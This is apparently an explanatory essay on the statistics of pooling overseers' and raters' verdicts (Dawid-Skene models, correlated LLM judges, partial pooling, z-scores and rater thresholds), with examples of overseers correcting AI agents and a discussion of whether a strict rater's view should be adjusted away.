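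Pullin and colleagues note another problem, which is that the original procedure often estimates a rate of exactly 0 or 1 when the dataset is small. If Jon raised no false alarms in the data, for example, the procedure would rate any case he intervened in as certainly bad, whatever verdicts his colleagues gave. Their software adds prior information worth about eight imaginary verdicts per class, 60% of them correct. An overseer who caught five out of five bad cases would then have an estimated hit rate of about 75% instead of 100%. They also offer a version with partial pooling.

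With only three overseers, skipping the later rounds and comparing each overseer with the majority can misestimate her error rate, because her own verdict is one of the three that determine the majority. Walter and Irwig, in a discussion of error rates without a true standard, consider that comparison useful when there are many observers. In the example, Jon's intervention counted as a false alarm only when he intervened alone, so the first round estimated his false-alarm rate at 2.9% when it was really 5%.

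### Giving each annotator a threshold

Dawid and Skene's method gives each person one hit rate, as if all bad cases were equally easy to recognise. In 2010, Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed a model of image labelling that allows for borderline cases. Each image has a position *x* on a scale, and each annotator sees that position with some noise. She answers "yes" if what she sees exceeds her threshold:

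chance of "yes" = Φ((*x* − threshold) / noise)

The model applies signal detection theory with a separate threshold and noise level for each annotator, and it estimates both from the labels alone. The researchers tested it on 180 pictures of ellipses, which 20 people labeled as more vertical or more horizontal. Because the researchers knew every angle, they could calculate each person's true skill and threshold, and the model's estimates matched them well.

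Pooling verdicts with a method that ignores differences in threshold can give worse results than a majority vote. This happened with GLAD, an earlier method, in simulations where thresholds varied widely. GLAD estimates how able each annotator is and how difficult each image is, but not how strict each annotator is.

The model can also place images on several scales at once. For each of 240 images, Welinder and colleagues asked 40 people whether it showed a duck. Some showed geese or grebes, and some showed no bird clearly. Majority vote was right on 68.3% of images, GLAD on 60.4% and this model on 75.4%. The annotators fell into roughly three groups: one separated ducks from everything else, another also accepted grebes, and a third accepted both grebes and geese.

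On a single scale, the third group would look like people with a low threshold for saying "duck", but telling them to be more cautious wouldn't teach them what a goose looks like. Overseers of a coding agent could differ in the same way if some of them didn't know that a certain command deletes backups.

The result also shows that a large panel helps little when its members share a misunderstanding. If 40 people each had a 60% chance of being right about every image and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

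### When overseers make the same mistakes

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if overseers' errors are independent once we know whether the case is bad. That is least plausible for people who look at the same evidence. Suppose the strict and lenient overseers from the first example receive exactly the same signal and differ only in their cut-offs. The lenient one then never intervenes alone, because any signal above her cut-off is also above her colleague's. With 1,000 cases, the expected results are:

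| Who intervened | Cases if errors are independent | Chance bad | Cases if both see the same signal | Chance bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 75 | 76% | 105 | 57% |
| Only the strict one | 380 | 10% | 350 | 10% |
| Only the lenient one | 30 | 10% | 0 | – |
| Neither | 515 | 0.4% | 545 | 0.9% |

When both intervene, the strict overseer's verdict adds nothing to the lenient one's, but the formula would still count it and give 76% instead of 57%. Two overseers still help somewhat, because they sort cases into three groups instead of two. The developer can check the log for this problem. If a lenient overseer almost never intervenes without the strict one, the two are probably responding to the same thing.

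Shared errors can even reverse the combined verdict. Suppose Jon has trained a new colleague who always decides as he does. Both intervene, but Mara stays silent, and her errors are independent of theirs. The formula multiplies the odds by 12 for each intervention and divides them by 12 for Mara's silence, which gives a 57% chance that the case is bad. The correct figure is 10%, because the colleague's verdict copies Jon's and adds no evidence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that such reversals can happen even when the analyst knows every judge's individual error rates exactly. Dawid and Skene's method is also vulnerable, because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy and so tends to overrate people who copy each other.

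When all overseers share a blind spot, their silence can't fully rule out a bad action. Suppose that 5 of every 100 bad actions look harmless to every overseer, perhaps because the damage happens in a file that none of them opens. If 900 of 1,000 actions are acceptable and 100 are bad, 5 of the bad ones look the same as the acceptable ones. However many overseers stay silent, the chance that an action is bad can't fall below 5 in 905, or about 0.6%, although the formula would let it fall toward zero. No analysis of the verdicts can reveal those five actions, so the developer has to find them through later outcomes or planted errors.

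Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly in language models that act as judges. A common summary is the effective number of independent votes,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer. On the main dataset, *r* was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if models with the same individual error rates had erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases.

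Some of those "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions that also divided the human annotators. But on items where at least 80% of the humans agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8. That estimate assumes people drawn at random from a large pool, and a small team with the same training may share more errors.

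More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority verdict was correct slightly more often with those three models (93.3%) than with the mixed panel of eleven (91.5%). The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, and doesn't by itself predict how often the majority will be right.

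The average correlation can also hide a small group of overseers that are wrong on the same cases. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers in 20% of cases so that judges that tend to favour an answer because of its position would be wrong together. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but the accuracy of the retained majority verdicts dropped to 79%. A developer should therefore check which overseers make errors on the same cases, as well as the average correlation.

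### When elaborate methods beat counting

Estimating separate error rates for each overseer helps most when people differ in which kind of error they make. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the methods on panels of three simulated annotators. When the annotators' errors didn't depend on the true class and no annotator was worse than chance, majority vote recovered 85.4% of the labels and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7%. When error rates differed between the classes, the figures were 79.4% and 88.1%. Giving each annotator a single reliability weight was no better than majority vote in either case.

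The advantage can disappear when judges share errors. On Kohli's main dataset, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly below majority vote. On another dataset, it scored 89.5% against majority vote's 88.7%. Wullschleger and colleagues used six sets of crowdsourced labels with known answers to test a family of models that estimate annotators' abilities and items' difficulty. These models were more stable across datasets than most alternatives, but not always the best.

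The value of an elaborate method also depends on how much information each verdict contains. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, 2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they were discussing politics at family gatherings. Everyone answered on an 11-point scale. The researchers used up to 20 people's answers to predict how the other 19 had responded. They compared a simple average, adjusted toward the typical distribution of answers, with a neural network that could learn how each person tended to respond.

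When Kagrecha and colleagues reduced the answers to yes or no, the network needed about 17 people to match the average of 18 people's answers, compared with about ten on a five-point scale. A 4 from someone who usually gives 2 is more informative than a yes, which looks the same even when it comes from someone who says yes to almost everything. The benefit is smaller in practice because the network has to learn from a second group's answers. In an example with 10,000 questions, the researchers estimate that it would need 160,000 scores instead of 200,000.

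Strictness can still matter for yes/no corrections. In each comparison, the same people answered every question, so the mix of strict and lenient respondents never changed. Oversight panels often change, and a simple count is most misleading when they do. The study also aimed to predict a range of opinions, whereas the odds formula estimates whether a case is bad. And it tested only a method that learns from other people's answers, on one dataset.

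A developer can choose among the rules by testing them on cases with trusted answers. Hossain and colleagues did this with about 100 cases per dataset and selected plain majority vote for each of eight datasets about factual accuracy. An overseer of a mostly well-behaved agent would need a larger or more carefully chosen set. 100 random actions would include only about ten bad ones, which is too few to tell whether a rule catches 60% or 80% of bad actions.

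## Adjusting each overseer's scale when data are few

A developer who wants to correct for overseers' strictness may have little data on some of them. Suppose one reviewer has scored three answers and another fifty, both on a scale from 0 to 100, and both average 20 points higher than expected given the quality of the answers. The developer could treat everyone's scores as being on the same scale, or treat each reviewer separately and subtract the full 20 points from both. A third option is partial pooling, which subtracts only part of the 20 points, and a larger part for the reviewer with fifty scores.

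### The shrinkage weight

An overseer's offset is the amount by which her scores run above or below the group's. True offsets differ between overseers with variance τ². The offset we observe over *n* ratings also contains chance error, with variance *V* = σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of the noise in a single rating.

If we keep a share *w* of the observed offset, we make two errors. We keep a share *w* of the chance error, and we leave out a share 1 − *w* of the true offset. The expected squared error is

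*w*²*V* + (1 − *w*)²τ²

Ignoring the overseer (*w* = 0) gives an error of τ², and treating her separately (*w* = 1) gives *V*. To find the minimum, set the derivative, 2*wV* − 2(1 − *w*)τ², equal to zero:

*w* = τ² / (τ² + *V*)

The shrinkage weight is the variance between overseers divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance. This ratio is the reliability of the observed offset.

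Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated both variances for PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings. The variance between raters' offsets was 115.7, and the standard deviation of the noise was 23.5 points. For our two reviewers, those figures give:

| | 3 ratings | 50 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance | 184 | 11 |
| Shrinkage weight | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Estimated offset, if the observed one is 20 | 7.7 | 18.3 |
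| Typical error if we ignore the overseer | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Typical error if we treat her separately | 13.6 | 3.3 |
| Typical error with partial pooling | 8.4 | 3.2 |

With three ratings, estimating the reviewer's scale from her ratings alone is less accurate than using the group average, because the chance error is larger than the usual difference between reviewers. The two methods are equally accurate at about five ratings, where partial pooling gives each a weight of one half. With fifty ratings, partial pooling gives nearly the same answer as using her ratings alone.

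### Z-scores and percentile ranks

The table assumes that we know how good the answers were. Z-scores are a common way to adjust for strictness without that knowledge. The analyst subtracts a person's average from each of her scores, then divides by her standard deviation. Everyone's scores then have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Z-scoring removes every difference between two people's averages, even when it comes from what they scored rather than how they use the scale. If Mara scored only a bad system and Jon only a good one, both systems would average exactly zero. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives the example of a sentence with a raw score of 50. If the annotator's other scores are 25, 50 and 75, its z-score is 0. If they are 0, 25 and 75, it rises to 0.39, and if they are 25, 75 and 100, it falls to −0.39. The annotator may have become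 stricter or more lenient, or she may just have seen worse or better translations.

WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, ranked systems by their average z-scores. Knowles recalculated the z-scores and rankings from 2018 to 2020 without the scores for human translations that had been mixed in with the machine ones. Removing those scores should not change which of two machine systems is better. The order of the systems changed for 4 of 21 language pairs when annotators had scored single sentences in random order, and for 18 of 25 when they had scored sentences within documents. A batch of about 100 sentences in document order can't cover every system, so some systems shared their batches with stronger competitors than others did.

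Many of these changes were small, but one reversed a significant result. In the 2020 English–German data, Knowles lowered only the scores of the human translations. When Knowles divided those scores by 1.5, a system called AFRL ranked significantly above one called PROMT_NMT. Dividing them by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly above AFRL, although neither system's raw scores had changed.

Knowles suggests having every annotator score the same calibration set and using those scores to calculate each annotator's average and spread. WMT tried such sets in 2022, with up to 100 sentences for each language pair. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) found that annotators used the scale very differently even on identical sentences. One annotator never gave a score below 52. Another gave nearly all her scores within a few points of 33, 67 or 100,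 close to tick marks on the slider.

A third annotator scored every sentence between 83 and 87. The standard deviation of those scores is about 0.8, so a z-score would turn a difference of one point, which is about six pixels on some screens, into 1.3 standard deviations. Z-scores can equalise the average and the spread, but as Knowles and Lo point out, they leave the shape of each person's distribution unchanged.

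Calibration also adds proportionally more work when each person contributes little. The median English–Chinese annotator scored 3,600 further sentences, so a calibration set of 100 added about 3% to her work. For English–Japanese, the median was 800, so the set added 12%.

Percentile ranks change the shape of the distribution. If half of a rater's scores are 5 out of 5, a 5 from her covers the 50th to the 100th percentile and counts as the midpoint, the 75th. If only a tenth of a colleague's scores are 5s, a 5 from him counts as the 95th. In *ReasonEdit*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method on scores for written critiques of edited images. They averaged the raters' percentiles for each critique and converted the result to a normal scale. In leave-one-out tests, this method correlated slightly better than raw scores or z-scores.

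All of their raters had scored the same critiques, about 114,000 in total, so they had all seen equally good cases. A percentile is much less useful when a rater has given only three ratings. If the three scores differ, they become the 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles, even if all three answers were excellent.

Even so, z-scores can help when the raters' cases are similar enough. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, simulated repeated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They measured how often a second study preserved every significant difference found in the first. Z-scores made the rankings more stable, though the gain was often modest when the same person rated every system's version of a document and raters shared the work equally. The gain was larger when a few people did most of the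 rating, or when different people rated the systems' versions of a document.

Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because z-scores help most in poorly designed studies. They also measured whether a ranking repeats, and even a biased ranking can repeat perfectly. The quality of the raters' instructions matters too. *MetricX-24*, a 2024 paper on a Google model that predicts translation ratings, reports that z-scores often help when training on crowd ratings, but not when training on scores from a small group of professionals who follow a rubric.

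### A slope and an offset for each rater

PEBS, Raj's method, does not assume that everyone saw equally good answers. It uses a reward model, a program trained to predict how much people will like an answer, and describes rater *j*'s score for answer *i* as

score = αⱼ*r*ᵢ + βⱼ + error

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward model's prediction, βⱼ is the rater's offset, and the slope αⱼ is the number of points she adds for each extra unit of predicted reward. PEBS fits a line to each rater's scores, then shrinks her slope and offset toward the group's, using a separate weight for each. If a rater saw good answers, the model's predictions for those answers should be high too, so her high scores need not count as leniency.

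Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants with between 6 and 144 ratings each. The test repeatedly fitted the lines to four fifths of each person's ratings and predicted the rest:

| Method | Typical prediction error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| One scale shared by everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate fit for each person | 23.73 |
| Partial pooling (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the shared scale. Fitting each rater separately reduced it by 7.0%, so most of the improvement came from taking the rater into account at all.

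Most of the reduction in error came from the offset. Adjusting only the offset reduced the error by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slope reduced it by 0.7%. Adjusting the offset helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's predictions so that they carried no information, because knowing roughly what score a person usually gives was enough. This is useful for prediction, but we can't simply read the offset as leniency, since a participant may give high scores because her conversations went well.

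The offset may matter less on other datasets. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.7%, but adjusting only the offset or only the slope gave worse predictions than using the shared scale.

Harder tests on PRISM gave smaller gains. The error fell by 7.6% when Raj predicted people's later ratings from their earlier ones, and by 5.9% when the test left out whole conversations. On that last test, P-GenRM, a rival method that groups raters into learned types, reduced the error by 8.1%. Ratings from the same conversation probably resemble each other, so the original test was easier than predicting how someone will rate a new conversation.

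PEBS needs about five ratings per person to beat the shared scale, while separate fits need about 20 to match it. With around three ratings, PEBS does worse than the shared scale, probably because it must also estimate the variances and because three points are very few for fitting a line. Raj attributes this to the usual trade-off between bias and variance, but that can't be the whole explanation, because with the right variances the shrinkage weight never does worse on average than ignoring the rater, as the first table shows for three ratings. Raj recommends using the shared scale until a person has given five ratings.

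### Where PEBS fails

In one test with four base models, PEBS also made predictions worse for two of them. The test used HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. When the reward models were trained to predict coherence, PEBS cut the error in coherence scores by 42% with Phi-3-medium but more than doubled it with Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. The error also fell with Mistral-Small, but the result was too uncertain to count as a gain.

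The two models that failed gave nearly the same prediction for every answer, which left little information for fitting a slope. The test used five criteria rather than five people, so it provides little evidence about differences in strictness. But it shows that a developer should check the adjustment on held-out ratings before using it.

On MultiPref, where people compare two responses by choosing among five ordered answers, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.5%. A formula that had predicted the gain on four other datasets to within 0.2 percentage points predicted 18% here. PEBS assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a continuous scale, which doesn't fit a choice among five categories.

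Even on PRISM, the adjustment made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj is concerned that shrinkage pulls people with few ratings most strongly toward the average, and recommends checking its effect on minority raters if rare views matter. Whether a developer should adjust such people's ratings this way depends partly on whether their strictness is an error or reflects a view they hold.

Compared with fitting each overseer separately, shrinkage tends to give a less accurate scale for unusual overseers with few ratings, because it removes part of a real difference. Compared with using the shared scale for everyone, it tends to give a less accurate scale for ordinary overseers. The shared scale is already right for an overseer whose true offset is zero, so adjusting it based on a few ratings only adds noise.

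### Better predictions of whom?

The 8.6% measures how well PEBS predicts each rater's own scores, not whether it finds better answers for the group. Multiplying scores by a rater's slope and adding an offset can't change the order of any two answers when the slope is positive, so the reward model still prefers the same one. On PRISM, the reward model agreed with people's preferences in 68.3% of pairs both with and without partial pooling.

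In a separate experiment, Raj used the adjusted rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model in one run and by 12.9 points for a Mistral model across seven runs.

These gains are large, but they may not come from adjusting for raters. The adjusted and unadjusted rewards nearly always rank two answers in the same order when the same person judged both. Relabelling with the unadjusted reward model would therefore produce nearly the same labels, and the gain could come from replacing inconsistent human choices with a model's predictions. Comparing models trained on the two sets of labels would show how much the adjustment contributes.

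### Offsets cancel in comparisons

A developer who asks each person to compare two outputs doesn't need to estimate constant offsets, because they affect both outputs equally. In the notation of PEBS, the difference between a rater's scores for A and B is

(α*r*_A + β) − (α*r*_B + β) = α(*r*_A − *r*_B)

The offset β disappears, but the slope α remains. If A is one unit better than B and the chance of choosing A is logistic(α), someone with a slope of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and someone with a slope of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each annotator such a slope, but points out that a single number per person can't represent someone who is more reliable on some topics than others.

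Raj found that on held-out PRISM pairs, PEBS improved by an average of 5.7% on a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions, though the typical pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. But if the same person judged both answers in a pair, her offset cancels out and can't affect the prediction, so the improvement must come from the slopes.

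Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used comparisons to remove differences in scale between eight mental-health clinicians. For 57 questions about triage and record-keeping, the clinicians rated how valid each of five answers was, from 0 to 100. The team kept only which of two answers a clinician rated higher, and dropped ties. They then fitted

chance that clinician *a* prefers answer *i* to *j* = logistic(γₐ + αₐ(*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ))

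where *q* is how strongly the clinicians favour an answer overall. A penalty pulled each γ toward 0 and each α toward 1, which is another way to do partial pooling. The γ in this formula can't be ordinary strictness, because that has already cancelled. It can only represent a lean toward whichever answer the analyst lists first.

With these adjustments, the question writer's preferred answer was always among the model's top three, whereas without them it sometimes came last. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that this test is not ideal, since the clinicians could reasonably disagree with the writer.

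Comparisons don't show whether an overseer finds either output acceptable. An overseer may prefer one way of deleting a directory to another but think the agent shouldn't delete it at all. Comparisons also cancel only an offset that applies equally to both outputs. If Mara is especially strict about deleted files and only one of the two outputs deletes any, her strictness still affects her choice.

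### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Strictness also returns when people say how much better one output is. Each person then needs a threshold for how large a difference must be before she calls it "much better". Suppose Mara and Jon each compare a new version of an assistant with an old one, and the new one is better by one logit. Mara says "much better" when the difference she perceives exceeds 0.5, and Jon when it exceeds 2:

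| | Mara | Jon |
|---|---|---|
| New version much better | 62% | 27% |
| New version slightly better | 11% | 46% |
| Old version slightly better | 9% | 22% |
| Old version much better | 18% | 5% |

Both prefer the new version 73% of the time, so a plain comparison would treat them alike. But researchers often give the grades fixed values. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), a translation loses two points for a rating of "much worse" and one for "worse", whoever the rater is. With those values, the new version would lead by 0.90 points in Mara's comparisons and 0.68 in Jon's.

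Keeping only the strong preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does in its tests, causes a different problem. If a developer did this with Mara's and Jon's comparisons, 80% of hers would remain but only 32% of his. Mara would then supply 72% of the data, even though they had judged the same number of pairs.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the thresholds from the data instead of setting them by hand. For a reward difference *d* and a threshold ζ, the chance that someone's answer falls above the threshold is logistic(*d* − ζ). The chance of "slightly better" is the chance of passing its threshold minus the chance of passing the next one. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together. On 448 held-out comparisons, the paper's best method predicted the strength of preference to within one grade 73% of the time. Reward models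 trained by older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, did so at most 49% of the time.

But everyone shares the same thresholds in this method. Afsharrad and colleagues also moved some or all of the training labels by one grade, and the reward model's accuracy barely changed. That is encouraging for errors spread across the whole pool, but it doesn't test a pool in which Mara often says "much better" and Jon rarely does. The team couldn't have estimated personal thresholds because HelpSteer2's ratings are anonymous.

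### A logistic model for interventions

Refusals and takeovers have no score from which to subtract an overseer's offset, and no second output to make the offset cancel. A straight-line model like the one in PEBS can also predict impossible rates. If overseers refuse 3% of commands on average and one of them has an offset of −10 percentage points, the model predicts that she refuses −7% of commands.

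The logistic curve keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. With overseer *j* and case *i* from system *s*, the full model is

logit of an intervention = *a*ⱼ(*b*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)

*t*ⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

ln *a*ⱼ ~ Normal(0, ω²)

*b*ᵢ ~ Normal(μₛ, σ²)

The first line is the logistic curve, with a threshold and a slope for each overseer. In the other lines, thresholds, the logarithms of slopes, and badness follow normal distributions, whose variances the analyst estimates from all the overseers together. The developer usually wants to know μₛ, the system's average badness. The zeros fix the scale by setting the average threshold to 0 and the typical slope to 1. The analyst could model MILE's constant *c* the same way, with Φ in place of the logistic curve.

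A program fits the model by searching for values that make the recorded interventions and silences likely without moving any overseer further from the average than her data justify. It should average over how bad each case might be, to avoid the error that doubled the gap between Mara and Jon.

Partial pooling gives a finite threshold even to a new overseer who has never intervened. Suppose that we know how bad her cases were, that her slope is 1 and that thresholds have a standard deviation of 1. After *n* silences on cases of badness *b*, her most probable threshold is the value at which

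*n* × logistic(*b* − *t*) = *t*

The left side is the upward pull of her silences, and the right side is the pull back toward the average:

| Her record | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|
| 3 silences on borderline cases (*b* = 0) | 0.88 |
| 50 silences on borderline cases | 2.82 |
| 3 silences on harmless cases (*b* = −3) | 0.13 |
| 50 silences on harmless cases | 0.95 |

Fifty silences on harmless cases raise the estimate of an overseer's threshold about as much as three silences on borderline cases, because almost anyone would have stayed silent on the harmless ones. A z-score or a raw intervention rate would not account for this.

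Estimating an overseer's scale takes more data with yes/no verdicts than with scores. Under the same assumptions, the shrinkage weight reaches one half after about four verdicts on borderline cases. If the overseer intervenes on only 3% of cases, as users do with Claude Code's permission prompts, it takes about 34 verdicts. In practice it takes more, because the analyst also has to estimate how bad each case is. Estimating slopes takes even more data, so the model will keep them close to 1 for most overseers.

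Raj's results come from scores on a continuous scale, so they don't show how well this model would work on real intervention records. A developer can test the model in a similar way, by hiding some of each overseer's verdicts and checking whether it predicts them better than one shared threshold does.

Partial pooling can also hide a lack of shared cases. Suppose again that Mara intervenes on 50% of agent C's actions and Jon on 35% of agent D's, with no action in common. There is no unique answer without the bell curves, but the program will report one when they are included. If the analyst assumes that agents differ as much as overseers do, the program splits the gap of 0.62 logits equally and rates C worse than D by 0.31. If the analyst instead assumes that the variance between overseers is four times as large as the variance between agents, it rates C worse by only 0.12. The verdicts are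 the same in both analyses, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption.

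## When strictness is a view and not an error

Rater models and partial pooling let a developer move every overseer's corrections to a common threshold, but they can't show whether the developer should. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. All overseers judge the same quantity, badness, and differ only in where they draw the line.
2. Where an overseer draws the line carries no information about what is right.
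3. There is a proper threshold that everyone should apply.
4. The developer should therefore move every correction to that threshold.

This argument works well for exams because the examiners share a rubric, a candidate who gets a harsh examiner is simply unlucky, and the exam board sets the pass mark. These three premises are less secure when people oversee AI systems.

### Do overseers judge the same thing?

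If badness is a single quantity, we should find overseers who notice the same problem and still reach different verdicts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found something like this in HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labeled each online post and highlighted the words that justified their label. Pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or only offensive highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for pairs who agreed. Some of the disagreeing pairs highlighted identical words. This fits a difference in thresholds better than careless reading. But two people can point to the same insult and disagree about how bad it is, so we can't tell from the highlights whether they placed the post at the same point on one scale.

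*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the premise. In its model, each item has a true severity *V*, which rater *j* perceives as *f*ⱼ(*V*). The function *f*ⱼ can differ between raters, but it never falls as *V* rises. Two raters may therefore disagree about how much worse one image is than another, but apart from noise they should not rank the two in opposite orders.

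The team measures how well a rater's scores follow severity, using a yes/no reference that classifies each item as a violation or as acceptable. Suppose Mara and Jon each score 20 images from 0 to 2, and the reference counts 10 of them as violations:

| | Scored 0 | Scored 1 | Scored 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations among Mara's images | 2 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Violations among Jon's images | 2 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

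The monotonic precision area measures whether the share of violations rises with the score. Mara's shares are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 for scores of 0, 1 and 2. Her share rises by 0.4 from score 0 to score 1, by 0.8 from score 0 to score 2, and by 0.4 from score 1 to score 2. These differences add up to 1.6, out of a possible 2 on a three-point scale, so her value is 0.8. Jon's share rises by 0.8 from score 0 to score 1 but by only 0.4 from score 0 to score 2, and it falls by 0.4 from score 1 to score 2. His total is 0.8, so his value is 0.4.

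The weighted recall area is the chance that a randomly chosen violation has a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable image. It is 0.74 for Mara and 0.64 for Jon. Jon separates violations from acceptable images nearly as well as Mara does, but the images he scores 2 are no worse than those he scores 1.

A constant difference in strictness does not affect either measure. On a longer scale, someone who gave every image one point more than Mara would get the same two values as she does. A low value suggests noise or a disagreement with the reference about which cases are worse. Moving a threshold would not remove either of these.

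Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to AI-generated images that people from 30 groups, defined by ethnicity, age and gender, had scored from 0 to 4. The results depended on whose scores were used as the reference. Against the scores of experts with written guidelines, the groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision areas, although they separated violations from acceptable images about as well as the others. Against the scores of the rest of the crowd, the groups of Black raters had the lowest values on both measures. A developer would therefore conclude that Black raters judged severity poorly if the crowd was the standard, but not if the guidelines were.

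The differences also varied by type of violation. For sexual images, the monotonic precision area measured against the guidelines ranged from 0.34 for Latinx raters to 0.45 for White raters. For violent images, it ranged from 0.25 for East Asian and South Asian raters to 0.31 for White raters. Mishra and colleagues describe Latinx and Black raters as the most responsive to biased images, perhaps because the guidelines reflect their experiences. But Black raters scored 0.296 and White raters 0.294 on the average of the two measures, with margins of error of up to 0.01, so the data don't show a difference between those two groups.

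In a second dataset, of toxicity scores for 107,620 online comments, LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision areas against the rest of the crowd, meaning that their scores followed the crowd's view of severity less closely. Raters aged 18 to 24 followed it most closely. These measures can't show whether a group or the crowd is mistaken.

Experts with similar training can disagree just as deeply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists used the same eight-factor rubric, but their inter-rater reliability ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews they described different approaches, which the researchers call safety-first, engagement-centred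 and culturally informed.

Suppose a user mentions suicidal thoughts. One answer immediately gives a crisis line number, and another first asks what has happened. A psychiatrist who puts safety first may prefer the crisis line, while one who focuses on engagement may prefer the question. Changing the threshold affects both answers equally, so it can't reconcile the two rankings.

The interviews are better evidence for this kind of disagreement than the low reliability figures. The psychiatrists' scores also differed in a consistent direction, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and adjusting for severity could remove such gaps. Jafari and colleagues interpret a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa) of −0.20 on one factor as structured disagreement. But alpha would also be negative if one rater gave only 4s and 5s and another only 1s and 2s, even if they ranked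 every answer identically. The team released its data, so an analyst could fit a rater model to see how much disagreement remains after adjusting for severity.

A supporter of adjustment can reply that overseers should score each dimension of badness, such as immediate danger or rapport, on its own scale, and that the analyst should adjust each score separately. This helps when overseers agree on the dimensions and differ only in strictness. But the psychiatrists scored eight factors separately and had low reliability on all of them. Someone would also have to decide how much each dimension counts, which may be what the overseers disagree about.

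### A nurse who is strict about drug doses

Some strictness looks like habit. One of Knowles and Lo's translation annotators scored every sentence between 83 and 87, which is hard to explain as a view about translation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. They argue that developers should find out whether responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. If an overseer is strict only because of how a form is worded, adjusting her verdicts doesn't override a view she holds.

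Suppose a nurse and several colleagues review a chatbot's answers about health. A tenth of the answers mention a drug dose. The nurse flags 60% of these because she knows that a commonly recommended dose is dangerous for people with weak kidneys. Her colleagues don't know this and flag 10%. Everyone flags 10% of the other answers. Assume that the answers within each type are equally bad.

The nurse flags 15% of answers overall and her colleagues flag 10%. A model with one severity per person therefore puts her threshold 0.46 logits below theirs. The developer could adjust for that figure, or estimate a separate threshold for each type of answer and adjust for both:

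| | Dose answers flagged | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 10% | 10% |
| Nurse, before adjustment | 60% | 10% |
| Nurse, adjusted for one severity | 49% | 7% |
| Nurse, adjusted for each type of answer | 10% | 10% |

Giving her a single severity weakens her warning about doses. It also makes her look more lenient than her colleagues on everything else, where she is no different. The model with a term for each overseer and type of answer describes her correctly, with a threshold 2.6 logits lower for doses and the same as her colleagues' elsewhere. But if the developer treats that difference as a bias and subtracts it, her warning disappears.

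The developer can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the nurse is right. A nurse who distrusts every number because she was once blamed for a dosing mistake could flag exactly the same answers. Adding more overseers without medical training would not settle the matter, because they would miss the same danger. The developer has to ask the nurse for her reasons or have a pharmacist check a sample of the answers she flagged.

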